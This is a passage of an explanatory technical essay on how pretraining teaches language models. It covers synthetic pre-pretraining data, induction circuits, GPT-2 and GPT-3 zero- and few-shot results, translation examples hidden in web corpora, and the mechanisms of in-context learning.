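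The size of this effect depends heavily on the measure. Hu and colleagues also calculate that each token of brackets saved about 17 text tokens, a ratio they call the *marginal rate of substitution*. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* that the loss at the end of the full run was only about 0.6% lower than the baseline's. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was about 2% lower. These figures are compatible because loss falls slowly late in training, so the baseline would need many more tokens to close even a small gap.

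The controls are more informative than the headline figure. Training on random symbols first made the later training on text worse, so extra training steps alone can't explain the gain. The bracket strings also helped more than strings that imitated their short-range statistics without the matching rule, and more than an equal amount of ordinary text.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested the output of other simple procedures as training data, including sorting lists and removing duplicates. After 2 to 10 million tokens of such data, models matched the baseline's loss with 55% of the original web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. In smaller tests, training on brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a list from about 10% to 98%. Scrambling the order of symbols in the training sequences removed the benefits in these tests. Accuracy also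 fell sharply when the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept their values but destroyed their arrangement.

Cellular automata are even further from language. Each is a grid of cells that update in steps, all following one rule that depends on the neighboring cells. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, generated a new random rule for every sequence, so a model could predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from earlier grids. After training on 164 million tokens of this data and then on text, models with up to 3 billion parameters had 4% to 6% lower perplexity than the baseline and reached its final level 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. Training on automata first even helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

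### What carries over

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a general computation moving from one dataset to another in *What Survives the Reset*. They first trained small models on one of several datasets, reset everything tied to its tokens, and then trained the models on English. After 10 million words, a first stage in English had lowered perplexity by up to 45%. German lowered it by 35% and Turkish by 37%, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing English. English text with every word replaced by its part of speech lowered it by 20%, and brackets by 11%.

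The researchers traced the English advantage to an *induction circuit*, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. The first head marks each position with the token just before it. The later one, the induction head, uses those marks to find where the current token appeared earlier and predicts the token that followed it. After "a b c a b", it predicts "c", and it can do the same with any tokens, whatever they mean.

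They copied the model's first layer and the six heads of this circuit into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words of English, this model had 79% of the full advantage, compared with 37% for a model given the first layer and six random heads. When they randomized the circuit and kept the rest of the trained model, only 6% of the advantage remained. They also wrote the circuit by hand, using measurements from the trained model but none of its weights. This lowered perplexity from 88.4 to 70.5, slightly better than the 70.9 of the full transfer. The hand-written circuit contains no knowledge of English, so this gain must come from the computation alone.

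Other datasets seem to transfer something else. The models trained on brackets had no induction circuit when they moved to English, and their advantage was smaller but lasted longer. Hu and colleagues had suggested that brackets teach a model to expect the nested structure of grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 combinations of model size and training text. Brackets made models better at repeating a list from earlier in the text in all 12, but stably improved their grammar judgments in only one. Brackets therefore seem more likely to teach models to retrieve something from earlier in a sequence than to teach them grammar.

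Training on bracket matching can't teach a model facts such as the capital of Burkina Faso, however. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a learner and a data generator both started from random weights and used no natural data. The learner still became better at predicting natural data. The paper distinguishes regularities that hold across many kinds of data, which a model can learn this way, from facts about a particular world, which it can learn only from data about that world. GPT-1's pretraining supplied both, and its ablations can't separate their effects.

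### When transfer fails or does harm

A first stage of training can be worse for a model than starting from random weights. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, models that first trained on only a million words of text had 24% to 51% higher perplexity than the baseline after training on 10 to 30 million words of English. The researchers don't know why. When Hu and colleagues extended the bracket stage, they found that too much synthetic training also hurts.

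The choice of task also matters, and its effects are hard to predict. Removing duplicates from a list was one of Jiang and colleagues' more successful tasks, but it lowered average benchmark scores by 7.2 points in Yamaguchi and colleagues' larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task requires a model only to remember which tokens have appeared, without finding where, but this doesn't explain the earlier success.

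Useful and harmful features may end up in different layers. When Jiang and colleagues transferred a whole model trained to remove duplicates, the model scored 19% on the retrieval test, little better than the 11% of a model without that training. When they kept only its attention layers and reset the others, the score was 89%. This might also explain why Hu and colleagues found that training on strings that appear twice made models worse at English, even though continuing a repeated string is what an induction circuit does.

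Some of the reported gains are also unstable. Hu and colleagues' 33% came from a single run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated the method in six European languages, with three random seeds per setup. With their smallest models, 20 of 48 setups gave a gain with every seed, 6 gave a loss with every seed, and 22 had mixed results across seeds. English did best, with consistent gains in 7 of its 8 setups.

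A more serious objection is that the baselines were too weak. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4% gain from cellular automata, then started the models' token representations at much smaller random values. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0%, and the automata no longer helped. With well-chosen starting values, synthetic data still helped when models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when they had a billion. It also never beat ordinary text when the two shared a fixed computing budget. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, repeating them was a better use of computation than adding synthetic data.

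Yamaguchi and colleagues do find gains at larger scale. After 100 billion tokens of text, their 3-billion-parameter models with bracket training averaged 1.2 to 1.6 points higher on ten benchmarks, and a 7-billion-parameter model was ahead by 1.0 point after 75.5 billion tokens. But they ran most configurations only once and didn't vary the starting values. Varying those values erased the gain from automata. Any practical benefit for large models is probably small.

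This matters less for what prediction can teach, because a gain can fade even when the model still uses the transferred computation. Fittschen and colleagues found that their models kept using the transferred induction heads throughout training on English. Most of the advantage disappeared because the baseline formed its own induction circuit after 15 to 30 million words of ordinary text.

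## Performing tasks without task-specific training

GPT-1's records came from fine-tuning it on labeled examples of each task. But even before fine-tuning, a language model can assign a probability to any text, including a question followed by its answer. With a suitable prompt, someone can get the answer from the model's predictions without labeled examples.

### GPT-1 without fine-tuning

In 2018, Radford and colleagues tested GPT-1 on four tasks without task-specific training, using a different method for each. To classify a sentence from a film review, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. For exam questions, they chose the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability given the passage and the question. To judge whether a sentence was grammatical, they computed the average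 log-probability of its tokens and checked whether it passed a threshold. The fourth task was resolving ambiguous pronouns in Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and picked the one that made the rest of the sentence more probable.

The "very" trick classified about 80% of sentences correctly, according to OpenAI, compared with 91.3% after fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, the predictor scored below a simple "sliding-window" baseline. But networks with random weights did no better than chance, so the tricks alone can't explain the results. Scores also rose steadily during pretraining, which fits the researchers' hypothesis that a model learns to do many of these tasks because doing them improves its predictions.

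They ran these tests to find out why pretraining helped, not because they planned to use the model this way. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2*, an essay on Radford's papers, describes the move to using the predictor directly as gradual and "somewhat accidental".

### Writing the task into the text

The same sentence can be something to translate, shorten or classify. A system that only translates can model p(output | input), the probability of each output given the input, but one that does all three must also take the task into account and model p(output | input, task). Earlier multitask systems often gave each task its own part of the network. In 2018, McCann and colleagues showed that the task could instead be written as part of the text. A translation example then consists of the words "translate to french", an English passage and its French version, all in one sequence.

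GPT-2, OpenAI's next model, relied on the fact that a language model already handles such sequences. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argue that ordinary next-token training can, in principle, teach every task written this way. By the chain rule, the loss on one of these sequences is

$$-\log q(\text{task}) \;-\; \log q(\text{input} \mid \text{task}) \;-\; \log q(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{input})$$

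The last term is the same loss that supervised training on the task would use. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible must also predict the output as well as possible, so a perfect predictor of such text would be a perfect multitask system. Real training stops well short of perfection, but in the researchers' early experiments, large enough models did learn tasks this way, though much more slowly than with supervised training. One likely reason is that the answer makes up only a small part of the text, so most of the gradient comes from other tokens.

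Web pages rarely contain explicit instructions such as "translate to french", but they contain other clues to the task. One page in GPT-2's training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" After "in French:", the most likely continuation is a translation. Knowing the French word lowers the loss when it comes up, as with any rare fact, provided the model has also inferred from the context that a translation is coming.

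Summarization works the same way. People on internet forums often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short version of a long post. A model trained on many such posts predicts the text after "TL;DR" better if it can summarize. When someone then adds "TL;DR" to the end of a news article, the model is likely to continue with a summary.

### Why GPT-2's training text had to be large and varied

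If models learn tasks from examples that occur in text, the choice of text determines which tasks they can learn. Researchers had trained most earlier language models on one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or novels. They had also tried to build multitask training sets by hand, but the two most ambitious attempts combined only 10 and 17 pairs of a dataset and an objective. Radford and colleagues suspected that a system might need hundreds or thousands of such pairs, more than anyone would make by hand, to generalize across tasks, just as an ordinary system needs that many examples to generalize within one task.

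OpenAI built GPT-2's training dataset, WebText, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, a measure of other users' approval. After cleaning, it held slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The stated aim was to collect demonstrations of tasks in as many domains and contexts as possible, without assuming in advance which tasks the model would perform. The training objective named none of these tasks, but the researchers chose the data partly because they expected it to contain them.

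### What GPT-2 could and couldn't do

GPT-2 did best on tests that resembled its training. The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, set records on seven of eight datasets that measure how well a model predicts text, without training on any of them. One of these, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, compared with 19% for earlier language models. Its accuracy rose to 63.2% when the researchers filtered common function words, which rarely end a sentence, from its predictions.

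It did much worse on most other tasks. In the table below, F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the output overlaps with a human-written answer, summary or translation, with a maximum score of 100.

| Task | What GPT-2 received | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd schemas) | The sentence with each candidate filled in | 70.7% | About 64% for the previous best system |
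| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage, the conversation so far and a cue to answer | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| News summaries | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three random sentences, 32.8 for the best system |
| English to French | Example translations and a new sentence | 5 BLEU | Slightly more for replacing each word separately |
| French to English | Example translations and a new sentence | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system trained without translations |
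| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Example questions with answers and a new question | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

GPT-2's reading comprehension score matched or beat those of three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it often seemed to use shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its summaries confused details like the number of cars in a crash. Without "TL;DR:", the summary score fell by 6.4 points, so the cue did change what the model was doing, even though the summaries were poor. Radford and colleagues considered the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

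The translation and factual question tests weren't strictly zero-shot, because the prompts included worked examples. GPT-2 may have used these examples to identify the task, or to learn something about how to do it, which is a separate ability called in-context learning.

The researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate, because they had removed non-English pages from WebText. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French left in the dataset, roughly 1/500 of what earlier work on translation without paired examples had typically used. GPT-2 might have translated better into English than into French because it had learned to write English very well and needed only a rough understanding of the French.

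The researchers also checked whether text from the tests appeared in WebText, GPT-2's training data. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in standard language-modeling test sets did, compared with 5.9% that also appeared in the tests' own training sets. Excluding overlapping passages lowered accuracy on LAMBADA only from 63.2% to 62.9%. Copied test questions therefore explain little of GPT-2's performance. However, this kind of check can't detect practice on similar tasks. A page that translates a different French sentence wouldn't count as overlap, but it would still help teach a model to translate.

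### How much translation practice was in the data?

GPT-2's results have two possible explanations. The web may serve as a huge, unlabeled multitask training set, so that the model learns the tasks that appear there. Or the model may generalize further, to tasks with few or no examples in its training text. Researchers can test these explanations by finding the examples and removing them from the training text. Translation suits this test because software can detect a second language and match sentences with their translations.

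"English" datasets contained more foreign text than their users had assumed. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) estimated that six such datasets each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens in other languages. They read 200 of the lines that their detector had flagged in one of the six, an open copy of WebText, and found that 175 were entirely in another language and two contained translations. RoBERTa, a model trained partly on that copy, was better at identifying parts of speech in languages it had seen more of, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. A language's similarity to English predicted performance less well. These results are only correlations, because the researchers didn't train a model without the foreign text.

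*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights. Only 0.34% of the training passages contained translated sentences, but these passages yielded more than 30 million pairs between English and 44 other languages. The pairs were also good training data. An ordinary translation system trained only on the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for a system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

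Some of the pairs were in the format that researchers used to prompt PaLM, with the name of the language and a colon before each sentence. Others used the language's own name for itself, such as "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues put these native names in their prompts, zero-shot translation out of English improved from 31 to 45 on chrF, a measure of overlap in short strings of characters, mainly because PaLM wrote in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. With five example translations in the prompt, the choice of name made no difference. PaLM's earlier zero-shot scores had therefore understated how well it could translate, because it had often failed to identify the task from the prompt.

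Briakou and colleagues then trained smaller models with and without the translations. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, a model with 1 billion weights scored 12.5 BLEU with the translations and 5.1 without them. The score of a model with 8 billion weights fell only from 24.0 to 22.2, and the larger model still scored 17.3 when trained with nearly all non-English text removed. This is evidence of generalization, but it isn't very clean, because the filters missed some foreign text and the English-only model could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, many of which share words with English.

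*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* is a more tightly controlled study. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models from scratch on English paired with French, German or Spanish. Removing every document that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the data, lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations, about 0.3% of the data, raised it to 20.2. Restoring the documents that switched between languages without translating raised it only to 12.4, although there were about five times as many.

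Other abilities that involve two languages hardly depended on these documents. Models trained without them scored about the same on reasoning and language understanding tests, and somewhat lower on one of two tests that asked questions in one language about a passage in another. Looking for an explanation, Shao and colleagues compared sentences' activations in a middle layer and checked whether each sentence's closest match in the other language was its translation. It was for 93.7% of sentences in the model trained with the mixed documents and 92.5% in the model trained without them. For single words, the rates were 68.7% and 55.1%. The model trained without mixed documents showed the same weakness in its translations, where it often copied the English or lost details, for example by translating "kids" as "Familie".

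So the models learned to represent the meaning of whole sentences similarly across languages, even when no document contained both languages. They needed translations mainly to match individual words and to produce the right language when asked. This suggests the two readings are less opposed than they seem. A tiny amount of practice at translation may be enough because ordinary text in each language has already taught the model most of what it needs.

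Two other studies tie translation ability closely to practice. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that saw all its translation data at the start of training could translate at first, but lost the ability completely once that data ran out. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes further training of a model for Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered the score for translating into English from 38.0 to 23.2, without significantly changing results on tests of inference and commonsense reasoning. These studies don't establish how much large models need the practice. Shao and colleagues trained only small models, and in Briakou and colleagues' experiments the effect was much smaller at 8 billion weights than at 1 billion.

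### Numbers and facts

Arithmetic should be a good test of generalization, because the same rule works for every number. A model that has learned to multiply should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and public training data. They counted how often each number appeared in that data and had the model multiply each one by numbers from 1 to 50. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J was more than 20 percentage points more accurate for 24 than for the less common 23. Overall, it was about 78 points more accurate for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth, though even those numbers had appeared millions of times.

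Frequency mattered less for addition. GPT-J got 88% of sums right, with a 17-point gap between frequent and rare numbers. It converted decades to years almost perfectly when given eight examples, and frequency made almost no difference. That task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, so GPT-J may have learned a rule for it while relying on something closer to remembered products for multiplication. Razeghi and colleagues caution that they might have counted the wrong thing when measuring frequency for the decade task. Frequency may also partly reflect difficulty, since round numbers are common and easy to multiply.

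These results are about a fairly small model from 2021, and they shouldn't be taken as a limit on what prediction can teach.

Practice matters more for facts, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, because a model often can't work them out from a rule. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) reports that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents mention the people, places or things in both the question and the answer. The evidence was causal as well as correlational, and covered models with up to 176 billion weights. Larger models were better at rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about them competitively. Letting a model look up documents reduced the problem.

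### A model trained on text from before 1931

It is hard to remove every example of a task from web text, so another approach is to train a model on text written before the task existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

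The most interesting test was programming in Python, because the language first appeared in 1991. A series of vintage and modern models attempted problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Each prompt included randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model got 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. This standard is very generous, since it measures whether a model can ever produce the right program, not how reliably it does so. A model that gets a problem right once in 50 attempts on average has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100.

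The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with more training computation. All their correct programs were either one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small edits of programs in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoding function and changed the plus sign to a minus sign.

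Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That's possible, since arithmetic books from before 1931 have many examples of subtraction undoing addition. But a model that mostly copies, with a few random changes, might also make this one-character edit by chance in 100 attempts. It would help to know how often the model changed that sign compared with other characters.

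On standard tests, talkie also scored below its twin on average. Removing questions that someone in 1930 couldn't have been expected to answer closed about half the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, so these abilities evidently don't depend on the modern web or on test questions that leaked into it.

Two problems with the data bias the comparison in opposite directions. Some later text got past the filters, such as misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If postwar history got in, a little material about computers could have too, although talkie's programs were very simple, which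 suggests that its training data contained little code.

Text-recognition errors also make talkie look weaker than it otherwise might. All the old text came from scans, and transcription software often garbles it. In controlled experiments with the same amount of computation, training on raw machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Some of the modern twin's advantage therefore comes from cleaner text, and some from a different mix of subjects, so the gap in programming can't all be due to practice with code.

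Even with these problems, talkie is better evidence of generalization than GPT-2's translations, because the few functions in the prompt were probably almost all the Python it had ever seen. But its success with them was very limited. The translation studies found much stronger performance when even a fraction of a percent of the training data demonstrated the task. For models of this size, multitask competence seems to come mostly from unlabeled examples of the tasks in the training data. A small share of examples can help a lot because the model also draws on what it learned from the rest of the text. Calling GPT-2's or PaLM's translation a byproduct is therefore accurate about the training objective but misleading about the training data, which contained many translations.

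## In-context learning and how it forms during training

Given the prompt "drum → mm, lake → ee, shirt → tt, cloud →", most people answer "dd", because each example doubles the last letter of the word. They infer the rule from the examples, though they have probably never seen the task before. In-context learning is the same ability in a language model. The model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same, so what it learns exists only in its activations and doesn't carry over to the next prompt.

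The prompt "cold → hot, up → down, early →" looks similar but may require less of a model. Pretraining text contains many opposites, so the model only has to recognize which familiar relation the examples share. It is often hard to tell from the answers whether a model recognized something familiar or learned something new from the prompt. For instance, talkie could have been doing either when it turned an encoding function from its prompt into a decoder.

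### GPT-3's few-shot results

GPT-2's prompts for translation and factual questions had already included examples, with poor results. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the first large demonstration of in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They suspected that it would improve with size, as the loss did, so they trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. The largest, GPT-3, had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. They gave the models tasks with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

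| GPT-3's accuracy | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Word analogies from a college entrance exam | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word from rotated letters ("lyinevitab") | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
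| Restoring a word spelled backward | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3's few-shot trivia score set a record among systems that had to answer from memory, including fine-tuned ones. College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. With examples, GPT-3 also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. It probably wasn't reciting stored answers, because only 17 of the 2,000 test sums turned up in a search of its training data, and its mistakes included forgetting to carry a 1. The next-largest model, with 13 billion weights, got even two-digit sums right only about half the time. GPT-3 still did little better than chance at some comparisons, such as judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

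Examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. They added only 7 points on trivia, where the model mostly either has the fact in its weights or doesn't, but raised accuracy at removing symbols eightfold. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 was learning the word puzzles from the prompt, since it could hardly do them without examples and such puzzles are unlikely to appear in web text. That is plausible, but a low zero-shot score can also mean that a model misinterpreted the instruction, as PaLM often did when it translated into the wrong language. Brown and colleagues left open whether models generally learn tasks from the prompt or recognize them from training. They suggested that tasks lie on a spectrum, with translation closer to recognition and made-up puzzles closer to learning.

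Researchers had built networks that learn this way well before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues compare their method to 2001 work by Hochreiter and colleagues and to RL², a method from 2016. In both, slow training adjusts the weights across many tasks, and the network then adapts to a new task through its activations alone. GPT-3 was new in getting its tasks from ordinary text, whereas research on learning to learn usually relied on collections of tasks built for the purpose. In-context learning was therefore a familiar research goal by 2020, even though next-token prediction doesn't specify it.

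### Inside an induction head

The induction circuit is the best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt. This pair of attention heads accounts for most of the English-to-English transfer in the pre-pretraining experiments. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it in detail.

At each position in the text, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, and copies information from the positions that match best. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" again. For simplicity, treat each word as one token.

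In an early layer, a *previous-token head* at "Dursley" records that the token before it was "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" produces a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Dursley" and makes it more probable as the next token.

The circuit normally needs two layers. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out that "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" have no information in common until an earlier layer adds it. The copied mark is useful mainly at later positions, so copying it is also a case of pre-caching. Because the circuit works with any tokens, researchers detect induction heads by repeating a random sequence and checking whether, in the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence.

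Literal copying wouldn't solve "cloud → dd", since "dd" doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed that similar circuits in large models match tokens that are alike but not identical and complete patterns by analogy. They found heads that copied literally and also handled some more abstract patterns. They hypothesized that such heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models.

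### Why the ability appears abruptly

To test this, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict better when it has more of it. This difference stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then rose to about 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. For large models, this rise came perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training.

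Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was big enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve. The models' predictions also changed in the way you would expect from induction heads. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the name "Dursleys" after it had appeared once, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

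Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because of a common cause. The models might have learned at this point to combine information across layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each position's key could mix in the key from the position before. This "smeared key" replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models, which otherwise never showed much in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, points out that this result is evidence about how the ability develops. Removing a head from a trained model shows only that the trained model needs that head.

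In removal tests on small models made only of attention layers, almost all the measured in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run these tests on their largest models, and for some of those they had only about 15 snapshots from all of training. They described their evidence for large models as correlational.

The abruptness probably comes from how the circuit's parts depend on one another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held parts of a network's activations fixed during training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. Muşat and colleagues also found three parts in a simplified two-layer network, each controlled by one number. The first number sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it, the second how strongly the final item attends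 to the matching label, and the third how strongly the network outputs that label. Muşat and colleagues proved that these numbers always grow in the same order.

A simple calculation shows why such parts can produce a jump. Suppose the circuit's benefit were the product of its three parts' strengths. Raising one strength by 0.1 would add 0.001 to the benefit if all three started at 0.1, but 0.025, or 25 times as much, if they all started at 0.5. Training would therefore make little progress while every part was weak, then speed up sharply.

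### A law for when induction heads form

Earlier estimates of when induction heads form ranged from 64 million tokens to several billion. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings explain most of the difference. Batch size, B, is the number of sequences that the model processes before each update of its weights. Context length, C, is the number of tokens in each sequence. The number of training tokens at which induction heads appear is

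$$N = T \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, B^0.63 is about 5.7 and C^0.38 is about 13.9. Multiplying these by T gives roughly 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates of 16 × 1,024 tokens each. With a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048, the same formula gives about 820 million tokens but only about 390 updates. With larger batches, the transition takes more text but fewer updates.

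Predicted and observed values correlated at r = .986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size had no significant effect. Aoyama and colleagues trained only models of up to 350 million weights and used existing checkpoints for the larger ones, so the law still needs testing at the scale of current systems. Raising the batch size above 64 at a fixed context length made the transition happen earlier but left the model with a higher final loss.

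The formula assumes ordinary text, which is highly repetitive. To find out how much repetition is necessary, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from real statistics about which token follows which, and varied two properties. *Frequency* is how often a token recurs in the same context. *Reliability* is how often a recurring token is followed by the same token as before. If "Mrs" recurs often but a different name follows each time, frequency is high and reliability is low.

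Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.9, but not when the values were reversed, although both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs. According to the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to the boundary for induction head formation, a frequency of 0.1 requires a reliability of about 0.37, and a frequency of 0.01 requires about 0.89. Repetition alone wasn't sufficient. When the researchers drew each token independently of the one before and then imposed repetition, no induction heads formed by their main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying.

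### Function vector heads and few-shot learning

A model that predicts the 500th token better than the 50th is using its context, but it may not be good at learning tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the two abilities separately and found that they depend on different attention heads.

Two research groups had earlier discovered *function vectors*, compact representations of a task inside a model. To find the heads that carry them, researchers run many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites, and average each head's output. They then take prompts whose answers have been shuffled, for example pairing "cold" with "down" and "up" with "hot", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. If inserting a head's average output makes the correct answer more probable, the head carries information about the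 task. Yin and Steinhardt call such heads function vector (FV) heads.

The researchers studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each, they disabled groups of heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Disabling FV heads reduced accuracy sharply, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but a few heads score highly as both types, so the researchers also tested disabling induction heads while leaving the strongest FV heads alone. In models above a billion weights, this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than FV heads in all but the smallest models.

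This is strong evidence against the hypothesis that induction heads do most of the few-shot learning in large models, but they may still matter to how that ability develops. In the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually until the end of training. Many FV heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no heads changed in the opposite direction.

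Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads help the more abstract FV heads form. Alternatively, the heads that seem to change might combine induction with other functions. A good test would be to block induction heads during training and check whether FV heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. Until then, the emergence law is best read as describing when few-shot improvement starts.

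### In-context learning as inference about the document

The circuits explain how a model uses examples. A separate line of work asks why next-token training rewards this. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents differ in ways that nobody states. A page may be a recipe, a biography or a list of opposites, and a model predicts the next token better if it works out which. They call this hidden property a *concept*, c. An ideal predictor considers every possible concept and weights each by how well it fits the text so far:

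$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, c)\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a list of word pairs has a 10% prior probability of being opposites and a 90% probability of being loose associations. A word's opposite ("hot" after "cold") follows it 80% of the time in a list of opposites and 20% of the time in a list of associations. After "cold → hot", Bayes' rule raises the probability of opposites from 10% to 31%. A second such pair raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. A predictor that updates this way gets better at the task with each example, although its knowledge of opposites hasn't changed.

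On this account, few-shot prompting uses a skill that helps a model predict ordinary documents. A prompt made of separate examples differs from an ordinary document, but Xie and colleagues proved that inference still works in their setting if each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh this mismatch. They also trained small networks on artificial documents with hidden concepts. The networks learned in context, and the concept structure was crucial to this. They also reproduced some quirks of GPT-3, such as sensitivity to the order of examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same formula to large language models.

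Inferring concepts from the context helps only if the context contains information that the weights lack. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of labeled images to find which data have this property. In-context learning emerged when items appeared in bursts and when there were many rare classes, and it was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one sequence to another.

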